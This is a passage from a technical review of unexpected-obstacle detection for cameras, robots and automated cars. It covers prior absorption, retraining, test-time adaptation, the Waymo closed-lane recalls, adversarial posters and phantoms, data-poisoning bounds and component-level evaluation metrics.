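| Learning rate | Frames until absorption | Time at 25 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 72 | 2.9 s |
| 0.0005 | 714 | 29 s |
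| 0.00001 | about 35,700 | 24 min |

A higher $T$ lets the model hold more background states and shortens these times. With $T=0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.0005, the model stops detecting the mattress after 8 seconds instead of 29.

At first the road still counts as background, so the software raises no alarm if a crew removes the mattress. Once the mattress's weight exceeds 0.7, it may become the only background state. At a learning rate of 0.0005, this takes about 96 seconds if the two Gaussians are equally wide. If the crew removes the mattress after that, the software marks the bare road as foreground, leaving a ghost.

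The lowest rate in the table keeps the mattress visible for 24 minutes, but it adapts too slowly for sunset. If the road darkens by 60 grey levels in half an hour and the software keeps a running average of each pixel, a rate of 0.0005 leaves the average about 3 levels behind the true value. With a rate of 0.00001, the average is 48 levels behind by the end, and the software marks the whole road as foreground.

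### Two models, blocked updates and human checks

One remedy is to run a fast and a slow model side by side. Fatih Porikli and colleagues used this design to find abandoned luggage in 2008. The software compares the two results at each pixel:

| Fast model | Slow model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Foreground | Something is moving |
| Background | Foreground | Something arrived and stayed |
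| Foreground | Background | Something left and uncovered the old scene |
| Background | Background | Nothing has changed |

With rates of 0.005 and 0.00001, a suitcase moves from the first row to the second after about 3 seconds and stays there for 24 minutes, until the slow model absorbs it too. But a person waiting for a train also ends up in the second row, as does the edge of a shadow that has shifted. In a crowd, people keep walking in front of the suitcase, so the detection flickers and the software may restart its timer each time.

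The software can also block updates under detected objects. As Bouwmans and Garcia-Garcia describe, the update step normally takes in the old background, the current image and the foreground mask, so the software can use the mask to skip foreground pixels. A detected mattress then stays in the foreground indefinitely, but so does every false detection. If the software detects a ghost, for example, it never adds the bare road there to the background.

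ViBe partly avoids this deadlock. It updates only background pixels, but it also spreads their values to neighbouring pixels. Road samples therefore gradually spread into a ghost from the surrounding road, and the ghost shrinks from the edges inwards. A pale mattress remains detected because it does not match the road samples, but a grey tarpaulin would match them and fade away as the ghost does.

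Human confirmation is the third remedy. An operator can quickly tell a suitcase from a shadow if there are few alarms. But if each of 50 cameras raises 200 false alarms a day and each alarm takes ten seconds to check, checking them all takes about 28 hours of work a day. An operator who has dismissed hundreds of shadows may also dismiss the suitcase. If the model then learns the dismissed pixels as part of the scene, one wrong click stops it from flagging the object.

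The software can avoid much of the conflict by stopping the alarm without treating the object as empty road. After an operator confirms the mattress, the software can keep it on a separate list of known obstacles, with its position and the time it appeared. The background model can then learn how the mattress looks in order to detect when it moves, and the lane stays closed until someone clears it.

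### Editing a robot's map

A robot that revisits a warehouse also has to decide when to replace part of its map. When Xu and colleagues' system classifies an object as changed, it hides the old object's blobs, clears the space and rebuilds that part of the map from recent images.

Several safeguards delay this step. The system limits how much any single image can add to the evidence for a change, because one bad render or a hole in the depth data can look like a missing box. After detecting a change, it observes the scene for a short time longer before classifying the object as removed or replaced.

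The system also updates the expected appearance of each object, and a new image has more effect when the estimated probability that the object is unchanged is higher. For example, a new image of a box has nearly its full effect if that probability is 90%, and hardly any if it is 10%. This is a softer version of blocking updates, and it makes the system less likely to treat a replacement object as normal before it detects the change.

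DynamicGSG, one of the comparison systems in the same tests, deletes an object from its map as soon as a single image looks different enough. On a visit to the small simulated warehouse when nothing had changed, it flagged 55.9% of the objects, more than five times as many as the new system. Another comparison system, Perceive-Semantix, merged new detections into old objects 591 times in the large warehouse. A box merged this way has no entry of its own in the map.

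Even careful editing of the map made later detections of removed objects worse. When Xu and colleagues kept the map fixed during a visit to the large warehouse, the system found 61% of the removed volume at a false positive rate of 5%. When it edited the map as it drove, it found 44%. They attribute the drop to the newly exposed sides of neighbouring objects. Editing made little difference for replaced objects.

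A robot could therefore compare everything with a fixed map during the visit and apply the accepted changes afterwards. It would still need a temporary layer recording new obstacles so that it does not drive into them.

### Learned priors in unfamiliar conditions

A car's segmentation network usually stays fixed while the car drives, so it cannot learn to treat a mattress as part of the normal scene. The network can still become outdated when roads, weather or cameras differ from the training data.

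For example, Chan and colleagues tested embedding density, which models how common each feature is in Cityscapes, on the varied road surfaces of RoadObstacle21. In their table, a real obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the prediction exceeds 25%, and a predicted component counts as false if no more than 25% of its pixels lie on real obstacles.

| Method | Obstacles found, out of 388 | False components |
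|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 133 | 1,494 |
| Embedding density | 243 | 10,972 |
| Maximised entropy | 252 | 151 |

Embedding density found almost as many obstacles as maximised entropy, but it raised 73 times as many false alarms, about 34 per image. The prior made the detector flag ordinary road as anomalous, as one would expect when a description of German asphalt is applied to other surfaces.

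Chan and colleagues collected 85 further images at night and in extreme weather, such as snowstorms, but excluded them from their benchmark experiments because the domain shift was so large.

For ComsAmy, a newer benchmark, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 468 images from the internet, 250 in clear weather and 218 in rain, snow, fog, sandstorms or darkness. In *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, they tested existing methods on both groups and proposed DiffEEL, a new way of training with outlier data.

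| Method | AuPRC: clear | AuPRC: adverse | FPR95: clear | FPR95: adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.9% | 19.3% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| PEBAL | 40.4% | 21.3% | 55.4% | 84.2% |
| RPL | 65.4% | 49.7% | 43.6% | 61.4% |
| RPL with DiffEEL | 72.5% | 54.7% | 32.9% | 47.3% |

Every method in the table does much worse in adverse conditions. Random scores would get an AuPRC of about 13% on the whole set, so maximum softmax and PEBAL are not far above chance. Xia and colleagues split the results by condition and found that performance dropped more in rain, blizzards and sandstorms than at night or in frost or fog.

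The two groups show different scenes and objects, so the weather may not explain the whole gap. Photographs of the same object on the same road in sun and in rain would isolate the effect of the weather.

DiffEEL uses an image generator to create unfamiliar objects and blends them into Cityscapes streets with matching size, position and lighting. It also trains the network with a combination of energy and entropy. These changes improved RPL in both kinds of weather, but the difference in AuPRC between them grew slightly, from 16 to 18 percentage points. This is unsurprising because the backgrounds were still clear-weather Cityscapes streets. More varied outliers help a network recognise unfamiliar objects, but it also needs training on ordinary streets in the rain.

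### Retraining without forgetting

Training the network only on rainy and snowy streets can make it worse at the scenes it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) took a network trained on Cityscapes and trained it further on ACDC, a set of street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The network's overlap with the correct labels on Cityscapes fell from 61.5% to 41.6%.

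Training on both datasets together gave 62.0% on Cityscapes and 61.4% on ACDC. In this test, replacing the old Cityscapes images with generated imitations lowered the Cityscapes result to 29.9%. A car maker that still has its old images should therefore include them whenever it retrains.

For developers who don't have the old data, Muralidhara and colleagues train a separate segmentation network for each condition. They pair each network with a small autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The software runs a new image through all the autoencoders and uses the segmentation network whose autoencoder reconstructs the image best. Adding a snow network doesn't change the clear-weather network.

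The selection was 100% correct between Cityscapes and ACDC, although the autoencoders may have partly distinguished the datasets by camera and location rather than weather. It was 77% correct among five simulated conditions. The method picks the best match even when none fits, so a car in its first sandstorm would still get the closest network. A limit on the restoration error could catch such cases.

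A nearest-neighbour detector is easier to update because a developer can add images of snowy streets to its memory. However, if those images contain an unexpected object, the detector may start treating that object as normal. The mattress patch from the earlier example had similarities of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.48 to its three nearest neighbours and an anomaly score of 0.49. If one of the added images contains the same mattress, with a similarity of 0.98, the score falls to 0.32. Three such images reduce it to 0.02. Consecutive video frames could easily supply all three, so someone has to check new images for unexpected objects before adding them to the memory.

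### Adapting while the car drives

Test-time adaptation changes the network during use, without human labels. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, describe a common version with two copies of the network, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher labels the new image and several altered copies of it, and averages the results for the copies.
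2. Where confidence is high, the software uses the teacher's direct answer as the training label. Elsewhere it uses the average.
3. The student trains on these labels.
4. The teacher's parameters move a little way towards the student's.

The teacher's mistakes become training labels, so errors can build up. At night, for example, the network may label sky under streetlights as trees and then train on that label. Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by setting a separate confidence threshold for each class in each image and giving more weight to classes that are difficult for the network.

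This procedure could also train the network to mistake a mattress for road. Step 2 assigns every pixel a label from the known classes, whether the software uses the direct answer or the average. If the teacher labels the mattress as road, the student learns to give it the same label with more confidence.

Older methods that train the network to reduce the entropy of its predictions have the same weakness. Suppose the network gives a mattress pixel a 60% probability of being road and 40% of being a truck. If adaptation raises the road probability to 90%, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33, and a detector that uses entropy as its score may no longer flag the pixel.

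This effect is stronger the more the car sees of the object. A mattress passed once covers few pixels in few frames, so it probably has little effect. A shuttle that passes the same dumped mattress every ten minutes for a week is at much greater risk. Lee and colleagues tested only how well the network recognised known classes, so they did not measure this effect.

*ATTA* (2023), by Zhitong Gao and colleagues, first uses general features of the whole image to estimate whether the domain has shifted, and adapts the network accordingly. It then detects unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel. Gao and colleagues reported better detection both with and without a large domain shift, so adaptation need not harm the detection of unexpected objects if the method handles them separately from domain shift.

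A cautious developer can limit adaptation to the averages and spreads that the network uses to scale its features. These depend on the whole image, so an object covering 0.1% of the pixels should barely affect them, while rain or dusk should affect them a lot. The developer can also freeze the anomaly detector and adapt only the part that labels known classes. The detector would still raise false alarms in the rain, but it could not learn to treat the mattress as normal.

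### When the road no longer matches the map

Many automated cars also carry a detailed map of lanes, crossings and road edges as a reference scene. This map can become wrong overnight when a road crew repaints the lines.

A mismatch between map and sensors can mean that the road has changed or that the car has misjudged its position. A position error shifts all the markings relative to the map in a similar way, while roadworks usually change only some of them.

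John Lambert and James Hays (2021) built a dataset for this task, *Trust, but Verify*, from more than nine months of driving by automated test cars in six North American cities. Real map changes are rare, so they trained their networks mostly on artificial ones. These are easy to make by deleting a crossing from a map or moving a lane line, then pairing the altered map with an unaltered street. Networks trained this way could also detect real changes.

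Several cars can check one another's reports of changes. Suppose each car notices a real change 70% of the time and wrongly reports one at a given place 5% of the time. If the operator requires reports from three of five cars, it accepts 84% of real changes and accepts a false change at only about one place in 900. These figures assume that the cars' errors are independent, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figures would be worse. This method also doesn't help the first car to reach the roadworks.

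Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed parts of freeways in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of them passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles in June.

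The filing describes the defect as "failing to recognize the construction zone", giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It does not mention maps, and the field for the cause is blank, as it was in the version Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 17 June. The remedy made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave the zones more priority and reduced speed when a car might be in one. Waymo also made "operational changes" to help keep cars out of planned zones. The filing does not specify these changes, which could include updated maps or routes.

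By contrast, NHTSA records that Waymo "updated the vehicle maps" as part of its interim remedy for flooded roads. There is no similar statement about construction zones, which is weak evidence that maps were not the main problem there. An up-to-date map could still have helped in Phoenix, where the closures were planned in advance.

All vehicles had the new software by 29 June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Without the distance driven in each period, we cannot tell from these counts whether the June update reduced the incident rate.

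Waymo said that in "unusual circumstances" its cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries in these events and was still working on a remedy. In its reported explanation, Waymo does not attribute the problem to maps.

A car should treat a lane as closed if either its map or its sensors indicate a closure. It should stay out of a lane the map marks as closed even if the lane looks empty, and it should follow cones placed across a lane the map marks as open. This may delay the car when a closure is outdated or a few cones are stray, but the car won't enter a work zone because its map is old.

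### Deciding when to accept an update

Operators can watch for signs that a prior is going out of date. On a fixed camera, a slow rise in the share of foreground pixels on ordinary days suggests that the model is becoming outdated. A sudden rise across the whole picture suggests new lighting or a knocked camera, and thin strips of foreground along many edges suggest that the camera was knocked. In a car, the signs include more flagged components per kilometre, a higher restoration error in the autoencoders, and map mismatches that several cars report at the same place.

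A fall in alarms after an update is harder to interpret, because absorption also reduces alarms. The operator can check by placing a real box in view from time to time, or by replaying old recordings that contain known obstacles. If the updated system no longer detects them, alarms may have fallen because it is missing real objects.

These rules reduce the risk of accepting a harmful update:

1. **Use varied evidence.** A hundred frames from one afternoon may all show the same parked trailer. Images from several days and directions are much more likely to show what belongs to the scene.
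2. **Choose the alarm threshold on a recording without changes.** Xu and colleagues use half the frames of such a recording to estimate the normal errors for each object and the other half to set the threshold, so that neither step judges its own data.
3. **Test old conditions, new conditions and unexpected objects separately.** An update that halves the false alarms in rain is not acceptable if the detector then misses more obstacles in sunshine.
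4. **Keep the old versions.** The developer should compare each update with the oldest trusted version as well as the latest one. A series of small changes can add up to absorption, even if each looks harmless alone, and an attacker could bring this about on purpose.
5. **Do not let an automatic update turn an obstacle into free road.** If something has been in the lane for a week, the system may stop reporting it as new, but it should remove the obstacle only after a person or another sensor has confirmed that the lane is clear.

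## Attacks that hide objects, invent them or corrupt the prior

Weather and worn paint change a scene at random, but an attacker can look for the changes that a detector handles worst. To judge how well a system withstands attack, developers first need a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
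| Hiding | The detector misses an object | The object or something near it |
| Inventing | The detector reports an object that isn't there | The road surface, a billboard or the signal that reaches a sensor |
| Flooding | So many alarms that people ignore the detector or switch it off | Anything that triggers alarms |
| Poisoning | The prior comes to accept what it should flag | The data used for updates, or a stored reference scene |

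These attacks need different kinds of access. Anyone can lay a poster on a public road, while altering a robot's stored map requires access to its computer. An attacker can sometimes poison a model that keeps updating just by standing in front of the camera, because the model learns from whatever the camera records.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has a copy of the network and can calculate which change to the image would lower a score the most. A black-box attacker can only try inputs and watch the response, or practise on a similar network. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, assume an attacker who knows the detector. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the computer security rule that protection must not depend on keeping its workings secret. They add that attackers can often collect nearly the same data that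 an anomaly detector learned from. An attacker targeting a gantry camera, for example, could film the same road.

### Hiding an object

Most physical hiding attacks alter the object itself, for example with a printed patch on a car. In *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead put a printed pattern beside the object, a stop sign. They had full knowledge of the detectors they attacked, two versions of the widely used YOLO family.

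In digital tests on 500 photographs, the best patterns made YOLOv3 miss the sign in 67% of the images and YOLOv5 in 59%. In a simulated nine-second drive towards a sign, YOLOv3 always recognised the sign without the pattern but missed it 59% of the time with the pattern. A pattern made from ordinary photographs was not directly usable in the simulator, so a new one had to be computed from 242 simulated images.

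They also placed a printed pattern under a real stop sign and filmed it with a car's camera. They reported the real-world results as curves of the detector's confidence, which do not give a success rate. The effect was steadier at close range and disappeared when the camera was about 50 degrees to the side.

In the simulated drive, remembering earlier detections would help more than requiring agreement over several frames. The detector recognised the sign for part of the approach, so software that stored the sign's position could still stop the car there. Requiring agreement would help little because the misses came one after another in the last five seconds.

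These tests concern a known object. An unexpected object can be easier to hide, because the person who leaves it there can also choose its appearance. For example, a grey tarpaulin on asphalt can evade a background model that uses only colour, and placing it there requires no knowledge of neural networks.

### When the classifier loses the object

When an attack makes the classifier miss an object, a detector of unexpected objects may still report it, depending on how the attack changes the class scores. The following example uses invented numbers for a pixel on a car and the Rejected by All score, which is one minus the sum of the known-class scores.

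| Effect of the attack | Road score | Car score | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| The car score falls and nothing replaces it | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| The road score replaces the car score | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

In the second row, the classifier misses the car but the anomaly detector flags it as an unexpected object, so the system can still brake. In the third row, both miss it.

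An attacker who knows about the anomaly score will aim for the case in the third row. The method of Lin and colleagues could help with this. It lowers the detector's confidence and also pushes the network's internal features towards those of the same picture with the sign covered by a grey rectangle. An anomaly score computed from these features would probably fall too. However, their experiments target detectors of known classes, so they do not measure how often an anomaly detector would catch what the classifier missed.

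Computing the anomaly score with a network separate from the detector should make it harder to fool the detector and the score at once. Attacks that invent objects provide some evidence for this, because they often work much worse on a network they were not designed for.

### Posters that look like road

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvRoad, a method for making posters that cause a camera-based 3D detector to report a vehicle on an empty road. Each poster is two metres wide and four metres long and resembles the road surface, so a human driver may not notice it.

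They first inserted the posters digitally into street images, 7 to 10 m from the car, and tested six detectors. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. The success rate was 37% to 63%, compared with 6% to 45% for photographs of real vehicles used as posters in the same way. Without a poster, the rate was at most 1.5%, so chance detections explain very little of the result.

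For the physical test, they built a rig with a front camera, trained a detector for it and printed one poster on banner fabric.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sunlit area | 49% |
| Partly covered poster | 44% |
| Wrinkled poster | 40% |
| Shaded area | 28% |
| Indoors | 20% |

Lighting affected the attack more than damage to the poster did. Wang and colleagues did not test rain or darkness, where they expect the attack to work poorly. Since the detector was their own, the results do not show how a commercial car would respond.

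The attack also weakened when the posters had been made for a different detector. Posters made for one version of BEVDet, the simpler predecessor of BEVDet4D, succeeded in 25.5% of cases against a BEVDet4D network with the same backbone, but in only 10.5% against one with a different backbone. Between less closely related detectors, the rate fell as low as 2.4%.

The car's speed also limits the effect. At 20 m/s, a car crosses the tested range, which is 3 m long, in 0.15 s, or one to two frames at ten frames a second. If the poster worked only in that range, a rule requiring three detections in five frames would reject the false vehicle. At 5 m/s, the car would spend six frames in the range, and the rule might accept the false vehicle.

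*PHANTOM* (2025) reports much higher success rates for designs that exploit perspective. In the CARLA driving simulator, at 20 to 50 mph, the attack always succeeded at 7 to 8 m in sunny and cloudy conditions. In the evening and at night, it succeeded 50% to 100% of the time at 4 to 7 m. At 50 mph (80 km/h), a car covers 7.5 m in about a third of a second, too little time to stop. The paper presents these success rates as evidence that the attack is robust to lighting, but a simulator may leave out much of how printing and a real camera change a pattern. Wang and colleagues' physical test found a large gap between sun and shade, which is a reason for caution.

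### Projected pedestrians and brief stop signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) also fooled commercial driver-assistance systems with "phantoms", which are images of objects projected onto a surface or shown on a screen. They tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera that warns the driver.

The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road after a stop sign appeared briefly in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye camera gave false notifications in response to phantom road signs. Both systems have changed since then, so these results are weak evidence about the current versions.

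Accounts differ on how brief a phantom can be. Nassi and colleagues describe the Tesla as stopping for a sign shown for 0.125 s. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarising a *Wired* article, gives 0.42 s for Tesla and 0.125 s for Mobileye. The difference matters for a defence that requires an object to be detected in three of five frames. At ten frames a second, an image lasting 0.125 s appears in one or two frames and would be rejected, while one lasting 0.42 s appears in at least four and could pass.

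Such a rule does not protect against images that stay in place. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes printed advertisements that the Mobileye 630 PRO identified as real traffic signs. Its experiments showed that the device ignored an object's colour and surroundings. Some similar errors occur without an attacker. The paper gives the example of a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light.

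Nassi and colleagues propose a countermeasure that includes checking a detected object's colour and surroundings. Four small networks separately examine the object's light, context, surface and depth, using only the camera image, and the software combines their results. The researchers report a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives, and they also tested the countermeasure against adversarial attacks.

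A check that produces no false positives in 1,000 independent trials could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.3%. The trials also need to resemble the roads where the car will drive, because the check must not dismiss an unusual but real pedestrian as a projection.

### Agreement between sensors

A poster or projection has no height, so stereo cameras or lidar should find only flat road there. But a second sensor helps only if the software uses its evidence. The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors but braked anyway. Nassi and colleagues guess that it did so because of a "better safe than sorry" policy.

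If a car brakes only when its camera and lidar both detect an obstacle, an attacker can hide the obstacle by fooling either sensor. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, an attacker can invent an obstacle by fooling just one, but a real obstacle hidden from the camera is still detected as often as the lidar detects it.

If the car slows gently when one sensor detects an object and brakes hard only when two do, a poster might cause a slowdown but not an emergency stop.

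Attackers can also target the lidar. Wang and colleagues list published attacks that use laser pulses to hide real objects or create false ones, and others that use specially shaped objects that lidar detectors miss. They give the type of error but no success rates. They note that attacks on lidar typically need equipment such as laser diodes or industrial 3D printers, which makes them less flexible than attacks that use a printed poster.

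### How far poisoned data can move a prior

Poisoning is possible because a prior has to adapt. A prior absorbs some changes even without an attacker, but an attacker can deliberately shift it through a series of changes that are each too small to trigger an alarm.

Kloft and Laskov calculated how far such changes can move a simple anomaly detector. The detector describes normal data by the average of $n$ samples, called the centre $c$. It accepts a new sample if it lies within a radius $r$ of the centre, and flags it otherwise. After accepting a sample $x$, the detector updates the centre:

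$$c' = c+\frac{1}{n}(x-c)$$

The attacker wants the detector to accept an object that lies outside the radius. Each poisoned sample must be within the radius, or the detector will reject it, so each can move the centre by at most $r/n$. The attacker achieves this maximum by placing each sample at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the object.

If the attacker controls every sample, the centre moves by $i/n$ radii after $i$ samples. Suppose $n$ is 1,000 and a mattress lies 1.2 radii from the centre. The detector accepts the mattress once the centre has moved 0.2 radii towards it, which takes 200 samples.

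A detector that keeps all its data is harder to shift, because each new sample has less influence than the last. Its centre then moves at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii, so moving it three radii takes at least 19,000 samples instead of 3,000. But the accumulated data also makes the detector slow to adapt to real changes, such as new road markings.

How a detector discards old samples matters less than one might expect. Replacing a random sample gives the same average shift as the formula above. Kloft and Laskov also tested replacing the stored sample closest to the new one, which should preserve variety. The attack still advanced steadily, and did so faster when the data had more dimensions. This is discouraging for image features, which often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

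### Limiting the attacker's share

The attacker's position is much weaker if genuine samples keep arriving. Let $\nu$ be the share of samples that the attacker controls and $D$ the centre's shift in radii. On average, poisoned samples push the centre forward by $\nu/n$ per step, while genuine ones pull it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. The two balance at

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The average shift cannot exceed this value, however long the attack lasts.

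| Attacker's share of samples | Largest average shift |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 radii |
| 10% | 0.11 radii |
| 20% | 0.25 radii |
| 50% | 1 radius |

The attacker needs about 17% of the samples to move the centre 0.2 radii. With 10%, the attack on the mattress example would fail on average, no matter how long it continued.

This bound assumes that the detector accepts all genuine samples. As the centre moves, some genuine samples may fall outside the radius, and the detector then stops learning from them. Kloft and Laskov therefore limit the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds the limit, the software restores a safe earlier version and temporarily stops updating. If the attacker supplies 10% of the samples and the false alarm limit is 0.5%, the maximum average shift rises from 0.111 to 0.117 radii.

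They tested the theory on web traffic, using 20 kinds of attack on web servers. They calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The bound was therefore close to the real limit, at least for this detector and data.

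An attacker may also be able to exploit the false alarm limit by triggering enough false alarms to stop the updates, so that the prior goes out of date. The software should therefore alert an operator when updates stop and should not leave them off indefinitely.

### What the bound means for cameras

On a fixed camera, an attacker may control only a small part of the picture but every sample at the pixels in that part. For example, a parked trailer supplies all the values at the pixels where it covers the road. Genuine samples of the road offer no protection there, because the camera can't record any.

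Spreading the samples over time restores some protection. If the trailer stands there for five hours and the model takes samples evenly over ten days, only about 2% of them show the trailer. A model that learns only from the last hour lacks this protection.

A mixture of Gaussians can also drift without raising an alarm. Take the asphalt pixel from the earlier example, with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 6 and a learning rate of 0.01. If every new value is one standard deviation above the current mean, the mean rises by about 0.0024 grey levels per frame. It reaches 140 after about 16,500 frames, or 11 minutes at 25 frames a second. The model matches every one of these values to the background, but it would have classified the pixel as foreground if the value had jumped straight to 140.

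A slower learning rate delays this drift, and comparing the current model with an older trusted one can reveal it. The trusted model should come from the same time of day, or the comparison will raise a false alarm every evening.

Feature memories can be much easier to poison. A nearest-neighbour detector compares a patch with only a few stored examples, so a large memory gives little protection. Three stored pictures of a mattress, only 0.03% of a memory of 10,000 vectors, can be enough to make a mattress look normal. Kloft and Laskov's bound does not apply, because this detector does not average all its data.

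Using more neighbours forces the attacker to add more examples. With 30 neighbours, three nearly identical pictures supply only a tenth of the average similarity. But a rare, harmless surface with only five stored examples would look more suspicious. Another protection is to limit how many examples can come from the same place, day or vehicle.

Kloft and Laskov also suggest collecting new data for a period, such as 24 hours, before using it for training. During that time, the software can estimate the false alarm rate and an operator could look for unexpected objects. However, the detector keeps using its old prior until the period ends, even if the scene has really changed.

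### A tampered reference scene

If a robot compares its view with a stored scene, an attacker can fool it more directly by editing that scene. If the attacker adds a mattress, the robot will find no difference when it meets a real mattress there. Removing an object from the stored scene will make the robot report the real object as new on every visit.

A digital signature can reveal tampering with the reference file. The operator's computer uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the file. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one bit of the file has changed. An attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

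The signature cannot show that the scene was safe when the robot recorded it. If the mattress was already on the floor, the operator will sign a scene that contains it. An old reference's signature also stays valid, so an attacker could restore that reference after the building has changed. The signed data should include a version number, and the robot should refuse older versions.

Updates make this harder because a robot that edits its own map and signs the result has to carry a secret key, and an attacker who takes over the robot can sign anything. It is safer for the robot to store its edits in a temporary layer and for a separate computer to check them before signing the new reference.

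### Redrawing an image to reveal an attack

Image resynthesis, which redraws a street from its predicted labels, can also reveal that someone has manipulated an image. Lis and colleagues tested this on digital attacks that changed the labels across the entire picture, either by giving every pixel the same wrong class or by shifting every label. The redrawn image looked nothing like the original.

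The software compares the two images by summarising the edge directions in each and measuring the distance between the summaries. A simple classifier then uses this distance to detect attacks.

The evaluation used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Across two datasets, two segmentation networks and two attack methods, the AUROC was between 90% and 100%. An earlier method, which checks whether overlapping patches of an image get consistent labels, scored in the same range but had to compare 50 pairs of patches.

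These attacks are much easier to notice than one that hides a single mattress. If an attack changes only 0.1% of the labels, the redrawn street will look almost normal, and a single distance computed over the whole image will hardly change. The discrepancy network used to detect unexpected objects would be more suitable because it works pixel by pixel, but the attack experiment did not use it.

Lis and colleagues argue that their edge comparison is harder to attack than a neural network because it provides no gradients that an attacker could use to calculate how to change the image and reduce the distance. They did not test this claim. An attacker could still replace the comparison with a similar one that provides gradients, or try many images and keep those that pass.

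### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The road posters show that testing against a fixed attack can be misleading. Wang and colleagues compared AdvRoad with AdvPoster, an older method that produces one conspicuous poster for all scenes. As defences, they tried training the detector further on images containing the posters and using a separate network to find the posters and mask them out. The table gives success rates for BEVDet, except for the retraining figures, which are approximate and cover several detectors.

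| Poster | No defence | Detector retrained | Posters masked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPoster | 91% | Under 2% | 20% |
| AdvRoad | 63% | About 20% | 32% |

AdvRoad is a weaker attack than AdvPoster without a defence but a stronger one with either defence, because its posters vary and look more like ordinary road. A developer who tested only AdvPoster could wrongly conclude that retraining had solved the problem.

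A proper test lets the attacker design a new attack after the defence is in place. For image resynthesis, the attacker should know the segmentation network, the generator and the comparison step, and try to fool all three together. The attack succeeds only if the object stays hidden and the system raises no alarm about manipulation. Testers should also measure false alarms on ordinary images, since people may switch off a defence that often rejects normal scenes, which would help an attacker.

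Even then, a failed attack shows only that this attacker did not find a weakness with the time and computing power available. Kloft and Laskov's mathematical bound, by contrast, covers every strategy that satisfies their assumptions, including strategies nobody has tried. An operator who relies on it has to check those assumptions, especially that no attacker can supply more than the assumed share of the data.

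## Testing whether unexpected objects are detected

A developer has to find out how often the system misses an object on the road and how often it reacts when nothing is there, even though most such objects got there by accident and nobody has tried to hide them. Public benchmarks measure only how well a detector separates labelled pixels, points or regions in a fixed set of recordings, so a detector can score highly and still miss many objects.

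### Why pixel scores mislead

If the only unexpected object in a 1920 by 1080 image is a 30 cm box at 40 m, covering 225 pixels, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 214 pixels of the box and about 20,700 ordinary pixels. Its precision is therefore about 1%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flagged pixels to lie on the box.

Precision also depends on how much of the image the objects fill. Anomalies cover nearly 14% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21, so a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of 94% there. Mosco and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their lidar tests, where precision was often higher on scans with more inserted objects. An AuPRC measured on pictures full of large animals is therefore weak evidence of how precise a detector will be on a nearly empty road.

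Pixel metrics also give large objects more weight than small ones. Suppose an image contains three unexpected objects of 10,000, 400 and 225 pixels. The detector flags 95% of the largest object's pixels, misses the other two objects, and flags two 100-pixel patches of empty road. Its pixel recall is 89% and its pixel precision is 98%, even though it found only one of the three objects and two of its three detections were false.

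### Counting components

Chan and colleagues therefore also score whole components. For a true component $k$, let $\hat K(k)$ be all the predicted components that touch it, taken together. The adjusted overlap, called sIoU, is

$$\text{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap\hat K(k)|}{|(k\cup\hat K(k))\setminus A(k)|}$$

$A(k)$ contains the pixels of all other true components. Suppose one predicted region covers two sheep of 1,000 pixels each and the 20 pixels of road between them. The ordinary overlap for each sheep is 1,000 divided by 2,020, or about 0.50. The adjusted overlap leaves out the other sheep's pixels, so it is 1,000 divided by 1,020, or about 0.98.

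For a predicted component $\hat k$, the component precision (PPV) is the share of its pixels that lie on true components, written $K(\hat k)$:

$$\text{PPV}(\hat k)=\frac{|\hat k\cap K(\hat k)|}{|\hat k|}$$

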